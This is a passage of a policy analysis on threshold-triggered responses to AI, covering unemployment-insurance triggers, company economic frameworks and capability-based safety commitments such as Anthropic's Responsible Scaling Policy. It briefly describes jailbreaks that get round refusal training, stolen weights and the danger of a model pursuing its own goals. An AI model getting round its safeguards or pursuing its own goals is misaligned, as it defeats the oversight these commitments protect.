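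These losses belong in *C*, and leaving them out sets the bar too low. Supporters of early action often argue that being unprepared for advanced AI would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues partly agree but warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution, because someone can always point to a worse catastrophe. A government also has to ask how much of the catastrophe a particular rule would prevent. If a testing law would stop only 1% of a loss of 20,000, then *L* is 200.

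### Matching the evidence to the policy

Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on demonstrated capability and economic policy on observed effects. They would keep support for research and computing infrastructure steady whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting long projects is expensive.

The decision rule helps explain the split. A test can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone uses it, but by the time a government sees the effects, most of the chance to prevent harm may be gone. If *f* is 0.9, the bar with the original costs is only about 5%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and get access to models before release. They don't think a worrying test result is enough by itself, and say officials should also consider whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders and what practical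 obstacles an attacker would still face.

Governments usually have more room to adjust their response to economic harms. They can raise payments to displaced workers as job losses grow and lower them if the problem fades, which lets them correct mistakes. But delay can still do lasting damage to people who can't find work at the start of their careers, even when national statistics show little change.

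An effect can be observed before anyone has proved that AI caused it, and some policies need stronger evidence of the cause than others. Economists still disagree about why American employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, nearly four years after the decline began. A rule that slows the use of AI needs good evidence that AI is the cause, because it would be useless if high interest rates were responsible. Income support needs much less, because a laid-off accountant needs the money whatever caused the layoff.

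Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to economic policy assumes disruption will unfold over years. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, workers could lose their jobs faster than schemes could retrain them, and comparable new jobs might not appear in time. The researchers therefore want benefit systems built in advance. A government could use evidence about AI capabilities to decide when to build these systems, and evidence about jobs to decide when to start paying benefits.

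## Economic policies that switch on at a threshold

The United States already has a benefit that starts when job statistics pass a threshold. Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. If a state's unemployment is high enough, the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks, and the federal government normally pays half the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI companies and senators now propose similar triggers to respond to job losses from AI, and these could repeat several of the programme's mistakes.

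### How Extended Benefits switches on and off

The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the workers whom the insurance covers. Call its average over the latest 13 weeks *I*, and its averages for the same 13 weeks of the previous two years *I*₁ and *I*₂. A state must pay Extended Benefits when

*I* ≥ 5% and *I* ≥ 1.2 × (*I*₁ + *I*₂)/2.

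States can also adopt looser triggers. One takes effect when the insured rate reaches 6%, regardless of the rate in earlier years. Another uses the total unemployment rate, which comes from a household survey and counts everyone who is out of work and looking for a job. It takes effect at 6.5% if the rate is also at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. At 8%, the state gets the longer extension.

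The comparison with earlier years, or "look-back", stops a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits indefinitely, but it also ends them during a long slump. Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there. The trigger fires at once. A year later, the average for the previous two years is 4%, so the look-back requires a rate of 4.8% and the benefits continue. After two years, the average is 6%, the look-back requires 7.2%, and the benefits stop, although jobs are no easier to find.

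In *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese recommend removing the look-back, having the federal government pay the whole cost, and adding more automatic extensions when unemployment is extremely high. They caution that these changes might not do much for the wider economy.

Another flaw in the insured rate is that it counts only people on regular benefits, so anyone who moves to Extended Benefits drops out of the figure used to keep the programme running. In a state with 10 million covered workers, 600,000 regular claimants make a rate of 6%. If 200,000 of them use up their 26 weeks and move to the extension, the rate falls to 4% and the extension can end. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how severe downturns produce this pattern, because a burst of layoffs is often followed by a long period with little hiring.

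The trigger also works unevenly across states, because the insured rate depends on how many unemployed people claim benefits. Fewer than 13% of unemployed people received benefits in Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia in 2023, according to the National Employment Law Project's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. If that share never changed, total unemployment in those states would have to pass 30% before the insured rate reached 5%. In practice the share rises in a recession, but it starts much lower in states with strict rules. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers using the total rate reached substantially more of the people who had run out of regular benefits.

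Governments can change the insured unemployment rate by accident. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), proposed in November, would require claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week. If some jobless people stopped claiming as a result, the insured rate would fall and Extended Benefits would start later.

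Congress has made up for these faults with one-off laws. The economist Kurt Mitman notes that the United States has extended unemployment benefits in every recession since 1957, mostly through discretionary decisions, and that the maximum reached 99 weeks after the 2008 crisis. Even the automatic programme needed ad hoc adjustments to work well in that recession, according to *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021). But relying on Congress is also risky, and expanded benefits once lapsed while unemployment was nearly 10%, according to Senator Bennet's office (2024). In 2020, new claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The National Employment Law Project argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) that by then it was too late for the sweeping reforms that bipartisan commissions had recommended.

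A slow indicator does less damage for extended unemployment benefits than in other policies. Someone who loses a job in January and has 26 weeks of regular benefits does not need an extension until July, so a trigger that activates a few months late may still be in time. A rule meant to prevent layoffs has to take effect before they happen.

False alarms could prolong unemployment as well as waste money. Anthropic cites research finding that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage job searches in the Great Recession and the pandemic. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, which uses five decades of state data, also finds that extensions have minimal effects when benefits already last a long time, but it finds a substantial effect on unemployment when they start out short. The first extension, which a trigger would grant most often, may therefore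 be the one most likely to prolong unemployment, which could help keep the trigger on.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019, Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a faster trigger for sending money to households at the start of a recession. The Sahm rule is triggered when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the past year. If the low was 4.3%, the rule is triggered at 4.8%, which means about 850,000 more unemployed people in a labour force of 170 million. A trigger set at 6.5% would require a rise of 3.7 million from the same low.

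The rule can trigger without a recession, as it did in the summer of 2024, when unemployment was rising partly because the labour force was growing.

For AI, slow change is the bigger problem. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, it would never be more than 0.48 points above its low of the past year. The Sahm rule requires a rise of 0.5 points, so it would not trigger even as the rate climbed from 4.3% to 6.7% over five years. A fixed threshold of 5.5% would trigger after about two and a half years of this climb, but would miss a sudden jump from 4.3% to 5.3%.

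### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework sorts its economic measures into three tiers by unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | About 5%, with heavy turnover beneath the surface | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, easier occupational licensing, better job matching |
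| 2. Recession level | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with a reformed trigger, aid for hard-hit industries, monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3. Transformative | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, more public spending on work such as care and teaching, and possibly universal basic income, public investment funds and taxes on AI use |

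Some of the first-tier measures, such as the capital accounts, must start before a trigger is reached. The accounts would give people investments that grow with the economy. Anthropic would extend existing accounts for children to young adults entering work, then to people in exposed occupations and eventually to every working-age adult. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,280 in five years and $2,650 in twenty. The accounts would therefore do little for someone who lost a job in 2030, and Anthropic acknowledges that they cannot compensate for permanent job losses that come soon.

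The evidence for the other first-tier measures is mixed. American research suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner and pay more tax, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has an uneven record, while short programmes linked to particular employers and industries have raised incomes more reliably. Tax credits for retaining staff can preserve jobs during a shock, but can also prop up unproductive firms.

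The tiers are imprecise triggers, so Anthropic's framework works better as a list of policies to prepare than as a rule for when to introduce them. The gap between 5% and 10% unemployment is 8.5 million people in a labour force of 170 million, and Anthropic gives no rule for what should happen at 7%. "Historical peaks" could mean the 10.8% of 1982, the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 has unemployment of nearly 12%, which would pass the 1982 peak but not the other two. The company also wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

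Anthropic also expects to withdraw some measures from the lower tiers if disruption becomes permanent. Retention credits look like a candidate, since they pay out only when someone keeps a job. Wage insurance would stay, with higher caps and longer-lasting payments. Unemployment insurance now bases benefits on a worker's former pay. Anthropic thinks this becomes hard to justify when people are out of work for years, so it would gradually move everyone towards a common minimum.

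The unemployment rate cannot show when to make that switch, because it could reach 10% either in a recession that will end in two years or in a lasting fall in the demand for labour. To tell them apart, a government would need to watch whether vacancies recover and how long people stay out of work. Even then, it could be sure only after a few years, and in the meantime it might subsidise jobs that will not come back.

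### OpenAI's safety nets and the Wyden bill

OpenAI proposed "adaptive safety nets" in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests that governments first make sure existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, can respond on a large scale. They would then define further support, including cash, training and wage insurance, that expands automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

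An online critic, YLH, points out that OpenAI does not say who would define the metrics, set the thresholds and control the data. Whoever set the thresholds could make them so high that the extra support never started. The phrase "AI-driven" also raises the problem of proving AI's role, which Extended Benefits does not have. A trigger that required such proof might not have fired yet, because the cause of the fall in junior hiring is still disputed.

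Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft bill from October, would build on existing unemployment insurance. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. Weekly payments would replace at least 75% of earnings, up to a cap of no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. The federal government would pay for all Extended Benefits. At 8.5% unemployment, benefits could last 52 weeks, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

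Blake compares the 52 weeks with the present 26, which suggests that 52 is the total. But the bill expands on one from 2025 that added the 52 weeks to regular benefits, for 78 in all. According to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025), the earlier bill provided for 13 extra weeks when the three-month average of state or national unemployment reached 5.5%, rising to 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%.

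The 2025 bill would fix most of the known faults in Extended Benefits. The first 13 weeks would begin when unemployment was high or when national unemployment rose suddenly enough to meet the Sahm rule's formula. The bill would remove the look-back from the insured-rate trigger and count people on extended benefits in that rate. People already receiving extended benefits could finish them after the trigger switched off. But the number of weeks available would still jump at each threshold. If unemployment rose from 8.4% to 8.5%, a difference within the survey's margin of error, everyone on extended benefits would become eligible for another 13 weeks.

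Both bills include a jobseeker's allowance for people not covered by unemployment insurance. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks and let new entrants to the labour force claim it. The allowance could therefore reach graduates who were never hired, the group AI seems to be affecting first.

The 2026 bill adds "Transition Wages" to support people displaced by AI while they retrain. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), Wyden would fund worker assistance with a new tax on data centres. Blake thinks the bill may be unlikely to pass, since Democrats lack a Senate majority.

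### What unemployment would miss

Suppose a labour force of 170 million includes 7.3 million unemployed people, a rate of 4.3%, and 1.5 million more people then lose their jobs to AI. That is about the number of white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute estimates employers never created. The effect on the unemployment rate depends on what those 1.5 million people do next. The table uses an adult population of 271.6 million, which gives the 2025 participation rate of 62.6%.

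| What the 1.5 million do | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Share of adults in work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the job losses | 4.3% | 62.6% | 59.9% |
| All keep looking for work | 5.2% | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| Half keep looking, half stop | 4.8% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| All stop looking | 4.3% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| All take worse jobs | 4.3% | 62.6% | 59.9% |

If everyone keeps looking for work, the unemployment rate is (7.3 + 1.5)/170, or 5.2%, and the Sahm rule triggers as long as the losses come within about a year. If everyone stops looking, the rate is 7.3/168.5, which still rounds to 4.3%. If half stop looking, the rate rises by 0.46 points and the Sahm rule narrowly fails to trigger. The rate stays below 5.5% in all three cases.

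People are more likely to stop looking for work when they think their occupation has no future, or when they are close to retirement or can go back to college. The unemployment rate counts jobless people only if they are looking for work, so it could understate the damage most when job losses are permanent. It also wouldn't reflect the pay cut of an accountant who lost a $90,000 job and took one that paid $45,000.

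Politicians already treat the unemployment rate as an informal trigger. Brookings suggests that low unemployment and a strong economy help explain why AI's economic effects were barely on the federal agenda before 2026.

### Combining indicators

When workers are displaced, the share of adults in work falls whether they keep looking for jobs or give up. As with participation, the clearest signal comes from people aged 25 to 54, the "prime-age" group. It includes about 130 million Americans, so if all 1.5 million displaced workers belonged to it, its employment rate would drop by more than a percentage point.

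The next table compares three possible triggers in different situations. The one-point threshold for prime-age employment is only an illustration.

| Trigger | 1.5 million lose their jobs in a year and keep looking | The same people stop looking | Unemployment climbs 0.04 points a month for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment up 0.5 points in a year | Fires | Misses | Misses |
| Unemployment at 5.5% | Misses | Misses | Fires after about two and a half years |
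| Prime-age employment down 1 point in a year | Fires | Fires | Misses |

A rule triggered by either 5.5% unemployment or a one-percentage-point fall in prime-age employment would catch all three situations. It would still miss people who moved to worse jobs. Catching those cases would require an indicator based on pay.

Letting any one of several indicators trigger a policy also adds false alarms. Suppose two indicators each catch 80% of serious disruptions and each fire wrongly in 10% of normal years. If their errors are independent, a rule that needs either one to fire will catch 96% of disruptions but give a false alarm in 19% of normal years. A rule that needs both will catch only 64%, with a false alarm in 1% of normal years. Real indicators often share their errors, especially when they come from the same household survey, so combining them would move the rates less far from the original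 80% and 10%.

Whether to require one indicator or both depends on the policy being triggered. Extra weeks of benefits end when the danger passes, so a government can accept more false alarms and act on either indicator. An unnecessary tax on AI or limit on layoffs could do more lasting damage, which is a reason to require both.

A government can also use different rules for starting and stopping benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would end a tier of benefits only if unemployment had fallen and prime-age employment had risen by 0.2 points over three months, so benefits would not end merely because people had given up looking for work. However, the proposal uses the unemployment rate alone to start each tier, so it would not help if people gave up looking before the rate rose.

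No combination of indicators will help if the agency that pays the benefits can't deliver them promptly and accurately. Many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. Anthropic notes that these systems took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. An automatic trigger removes the wait for Congress to pass a law, but not the delay in getting money to people.

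### The economics of slowing the rollout

Benefits help people after they lose their jobs, while the rules in Anthropic's second tier on the pace of displacement would slow the job losses themselves. The company cites economic theory to support steering or sequencing a technology's rollout.

Taxes and benefits are costly and miss many of the people who lose out from new technology. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in "Steering Technological Progress" that a government may therefore do better to steer technology towards inventions that raise the demand for workers, even if other inventions would add more to output. An AI assistant that lets a nurse treat more patients might qualify. If a government could compensate everyone who lost out, at no cost, it should instead let technology raise output as fast as possible and share the gains.

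Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo deal more directly with speed in "Optimal Gradualism". People need time to change occupations, so a shock does less harm if it arrives slowly. Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax on a new technology can benefit society by slowing the transition. In "Inefficient Automation", Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reach a similar conclusion even for a government that does not care about inequality. Displaced workers often cannot borrow enough to maintain their spending while they look for new work. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide to automate, so they automate too quickly.

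Suppose AI will displace 1.2 million people, and other employers can absorb only 50,000 of them a month. If firms displace 100,000 a month for a year, 600,000 people will be out of work at the end of it, and they will take another year to find jobs, for a total of 7.2 million person-months of unemployment. If firms spread the same displacement over two years, almost nobody has to wait for work. But firms then automate jobs six months later on average, which adds up to 7.2 million job-months of delayed automation. Slowing down is worthwhile if a month without work costs a person more than a firm saves by automating a job one month earlier.

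The answer changes if employers can hire more people when more are looking. Suppose each displaced worker has a 10% chance of finding a job every month, however many others are searching. The average search then lasts ten months, and the total time spent searching is 12 million person-months at either pace. Slowing down still lowers the peak number of people searching, which helps a benefits agency with limited capacity. The case for slowing is therefore stronger when displaced workers compete for a limited number of openings.

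Anthropic's threshold fits this theory poorly. The models support slowing automation while workers are moving to new jobs, but at 10% unemployment, 17 million people would already be out of work, 9.7 million more than in the earlier example. Slowing automation then would prevent only the remaining displacement. Waiting gives a government better evidence that slowing is necessary, but a sharp fall in employment in exposed occupations would be an earlier signal than national unemployment.

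Employers have so far responded to AI mainly by not hiring, so limits on layoffs would not address the present problem. They could even make it worse, because firms may hire more slowly if they expect dismissing people to be difficult. A tax on AI use would cover both hiring and layoffs, but it would also tax uses that make workers more productive. Countries with better benefits have a weaker case for any of these measures.

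### Help for any job loss or only for AI's

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* urges policymakers to act now to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". The Equitable Growth research centre's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for doing nothing. Economists have also called for early action in an open letter, "We Must Act Now".

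Not knowing whom AI will affect is a reason to favor general help over targeted help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of a subsidy for radiologists, which would have been wasted if they had turned out not to need it. Help for early-career workers could similarly miss people in mid-career. The article recommends making sure that unemployment insurance and other automatic support can handle any large shock.

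But general unemployment insurance replaces only part of a worker's pay, and only for a limited time, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Six months of payments may give an accountant enough time to find another accounting job, but not to train as a nurse. And without reform, millions of people whom AI may affect would not qualify, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.

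Authors at Brookings argue instead for policy that is targeted and adaptive. Targeting lets a government spend more on each person who needs to change careers, and adapting lets it redirect the money as it learns which workers AI is displacing. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Equitable Growth (2026) examines a long-running American attempt at this kind of help, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The Department of Labor first had to certify that trade was responsible, so two people laid off from similar factories could receive very different help.

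AI would make certification harder because a company that replaces its junior analysts with software may leave no public record, whereas imports of a product show up in trade statistics. A bipartisan bill from November 2025 would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (2025). These reports would be useful, but a company might exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or play it down if a tax depended on what it reported.

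The cost of a targeted scheme can also grow quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for "Automation Adjustment Assistance", which would start at about $700 million a year and expand or shrink with displacement. If 1.5 million workers were displaced, the starting budget would provide less than $500 for each. Giving each of them $10,000 of retraining would cost $15 billion.

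General and targeted help can work together if they use different tests. A government could pay basic benefits after any job loss, whatever the cause, and offer longer retraining to anyone whose occupation is shrinking, without proving that AI caused each job loss. Some of the money would go to people displaced by something other than AI, but they would need new careers too.

### The companies' stake in the threshold

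AI companies have an interest in where governments set these thresholds and in who pays when they are reached. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI published its ideas while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that many readers questioned the company's motives. A promise of generous support later could weaken demands for limits on AI now, whether or not OpenAI intends this.

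Anthropic has been open about part of its conflict of interest. In 2025, it listed taxes on computing power and AI output among ideas for moderate disruption, and acknowledged that they would directly reduce its revenue and profit. Its 2026 framework mentions levies on AI use only in the highest tier, as one option for further study. The company did not withdraw a commitment, because the 2025 list collected other people's proposals. But under the newer plan, ordinary taxpayers would bear most of the early costs, though equity in AI companies could help fund the first-tier capital accounts. Special taxes on AI would come only if unemployment rose above any historical peak.

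Wyden's tax on data centres would take effect without a trigger. It would raise money before large job losses appeared, but companies would have to pay it even if those losses never came. Legislators could also pass an AI tax in advance and set it to start at the same unemployment rate as the extra benefits, so that Congress would not have to find the money during a crisis.

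## Thresholds tied to what AI systems can do

Policies triggered by unemployment take effect only after people have lost their jobs. Few governments would accept waiting until after a biological attack to act, so AI companies have tied some of their strictest safeguards to what a model can do in tests. A test can give warning before anyone is harmed if it measures the dangerous ability and someone is required to act on the result.

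### The parts of an if-then commitment

Most of these rules are if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) analyzes one in detail. Holden Karnofsky is not a neutral source. He helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and he discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

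Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have this expertise, and very few of them want to commit mass murder. A model that gave the same advice to anyone who asked could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model could give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon |
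| Test | Experiments and question sets that estimate how close the model is to that ability |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights |
| Deadline | Before the developer deploys, or even stores, a model with the capability |
| Who verifies | The company's board and outside auditors at first, regulators later |

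The example needs both safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", phrasings that get around the training, and anyone who obtains the weights can remove the training altogether. A developer that publishes its weights therefore could not keep this commitment. Karnofsky does not settle which commitments make sense for open models.

People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, or whether they ever will, can still agree on such a rule, because it requires safeguards if they arrive and little more than testing if they don't. The approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky thinks governments may handle those gradual harms best by noticing them and reacting.

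The deadline is the hardest part to meet, because a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after it has trained the model. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when tests show that the capability is near. How near depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how often the company tests its models. If the safeguards take six months and the tests are three months apart, the warning level has to be nine months of progress below the dangerous level. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete 40-hour tasks. If the length of task doubled every 135 days, as it did in 2025, the company would need to set the warning level at about 10 hours. At the older rate of 210 days, it could set the level at about 16 hours. If the company planned for the older rate but progress followed the faster one, AI would go from the warning level to the dangerous level in less than six months, and the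 company could lose three of those months waiting for the next test.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had both a testing interval and a buffer of this kind. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. The company's methods could not predict capabilities well enough to establish it. Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

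### Tests that can rule a danger out but not in

The ideal test of the weapons threshold would compare how often novices succeeded with and without the model. Nobody can run this test, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these studies are slow and expensive. Researchers can also ask a human expert to play the part of a future model, then use the conversations to write automated tests.

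Most tests are much simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology. They are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but a pass is less informative. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous capability. Suppose also that every model with the capability would pass the test, but so would 60% of models without it. A fail would reduce the chance to zero, while a pass would raise it only to 29%.

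A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, which better prompts, extra training or access to more tools may reveal. A model may also pass only because it has memorised similar questions.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests for biological risk. Anthropic (2026) could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the test results did not show that it was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

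Anthropic had already turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, and says that when it was unsure whether the threshold had been passed, it acted as if it had. In that respect the commitment worked. But the thresholds were also meant to support the case for other companies and governments to act, and Anthropic's uncertainty made that case weak.

The "then" half of a commitment can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a commentary on the latest of Anthropic's regular risk reports, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had missed the gap earlier, and it has now raised its estimate of the past risk from chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who checked only whether the company had announced its safeguards on time would also have missed the gap.

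### Maps of which abilities lead to others

An AI system crosses a threshold for expert weapons advice only once it has the dangerous ability. Detecting a more basic ability that the dangerous one depends on would give an earlier warning. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find these basic abilities, called "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

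Researchers ask experts what current AI cannot do and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a "canary" if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is the only route to something important.

One of their examples is voter manipulation. Operators of online influence campaigns might report that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts could then map the skills a more convincing bot would need, and governments could watch for progress on the skills that the most other skills depend on. Chatbots have since become fluent enough to remove much of that obstacle. Governments could have used the map to see that fluency was important, but not to predict how soon campaigns would exploit it.

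Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to list the milestones for human-level AI, but drew the arrows between them themselves. Their three candidate canaries were flexible memory, the ability to break information into parts and recombine them, and the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as another person's intentions. They call the map "far from definitive". Other experts might have drawn different arrows and found different canaries.

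A canary is useful only if it appears some time before the danger, and the maps contain no dates. A good map might also speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor too many canaries than miss an important one. That is sensible when the response is to pay closer attention, but a false alarm does much more harm when the response is to halt a product.

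### Task length as a threshold

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, looks easier to turn into a trigger because it is a single number. Sarma and colleagues' example of AI completing software projects lasting several weeks is a threshold of this kind. But a rule would have to state how reliably the AI must complete them, because the required reliability strongly affects whether an AI meets the threshold.

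Suppose an agent has an eight-hour horizon, meaning it completes half of all eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task becomes half as long. It would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, but would reach 95% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A second agent with the same horizon, whose odds double only when tasks become a quarter as long, would reach 80% on half-hour tasks. An employer could leave the first agent unsupervised for much longer.

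The number also depends on how researchers fit a curve to the results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research notes on how much these modelling assumptions matter. The problem grows as AI improves, because METR needs tasks near the limit of what an agent can do. Agents now often finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more. To measure a horizon of several weeks, METR would have to create many projects of that length and find out how long people take to complete them.

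### How much AI research has AI automated?

Sarma and colleagues also propose that officials revisit their plans if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. This indicator is directly relevant to whether AI progress is about to accelerate, but companies measure it in different ways and get very different results.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A trigger based on the share of code that AI writes would have fired, even though one based on the share of changes made without human help, about 12%, would have been far from firing.

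Neither figure measures how much human work remains. Suppose 100 code changes used to take people two hours each, or 200 hours in total, and 88% of them still need some human work. If people spend 15 minutes on each of those 88, they work for 22 hours, and AI has removed 89% of the labour. If they spend an hour and a half on each, they work for 132 hours, and AI has removed only 34%. Code changes are also only part of AI research, which includes deciding what to investigate and interpreting the results.

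Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80% in May 2026. In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Anthropic now uses the speed of AI progress as a threshold, which is harder to measure than lines of code but closer to what matters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, treats AI research as automated if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold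 in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

METR's later estimate, about twice the historical rate, puts Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold but is too uncertain to show whether the company has passed it. Anthropic's own comparison is also stricter than one with the historical rate, because it requires double the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much. Two careful assessors could therefore accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold.

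### What companies did as the thresholds approached

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The early frameworks differed in how strictly they tied capabilities to responses. OpenAI's ruled out deploying a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and developing it further if the risk was "critical". Google DeepMind's 2024 version listed dangerous capabilities but let the company choose safeguards case by case.

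Anthropic's original policy defined "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards at each level. The company said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A revision in March 2025 set a separate threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals.

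On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause and the entry-level threshold, keeping only a much higher threshold, the doubling in the pace of progress.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing safeguards. The old policy would have required it, at a higher level, to protect model weights from theft by hostile states, but the new one only recommends this to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months.

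Anthropic's main justification is that one careful company cannot keep the world safe by stopping on its own. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but found that they still moved slowly as AI advanced.

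Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. The old policy also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled conversations in which Anthropic staff never suggested that the commitments depended on what other companies did. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

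Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first, then came to a more favourable view. They think being honest about a promise is better than leaving it in place when Anthropic would not have followed it in practice. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

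Verification remains weak. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if Anthropic itself judges that a model has passed the automated-research threshold and that the public version leaves out important information. Its oversight trust can also request a review. Anthropic has gone further than required by giving METR access to the February report. METR agreed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the company's evidence was not enough to show this. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff, and METR expected the company to make clear that one respondent had never directly given the reassuring answer.

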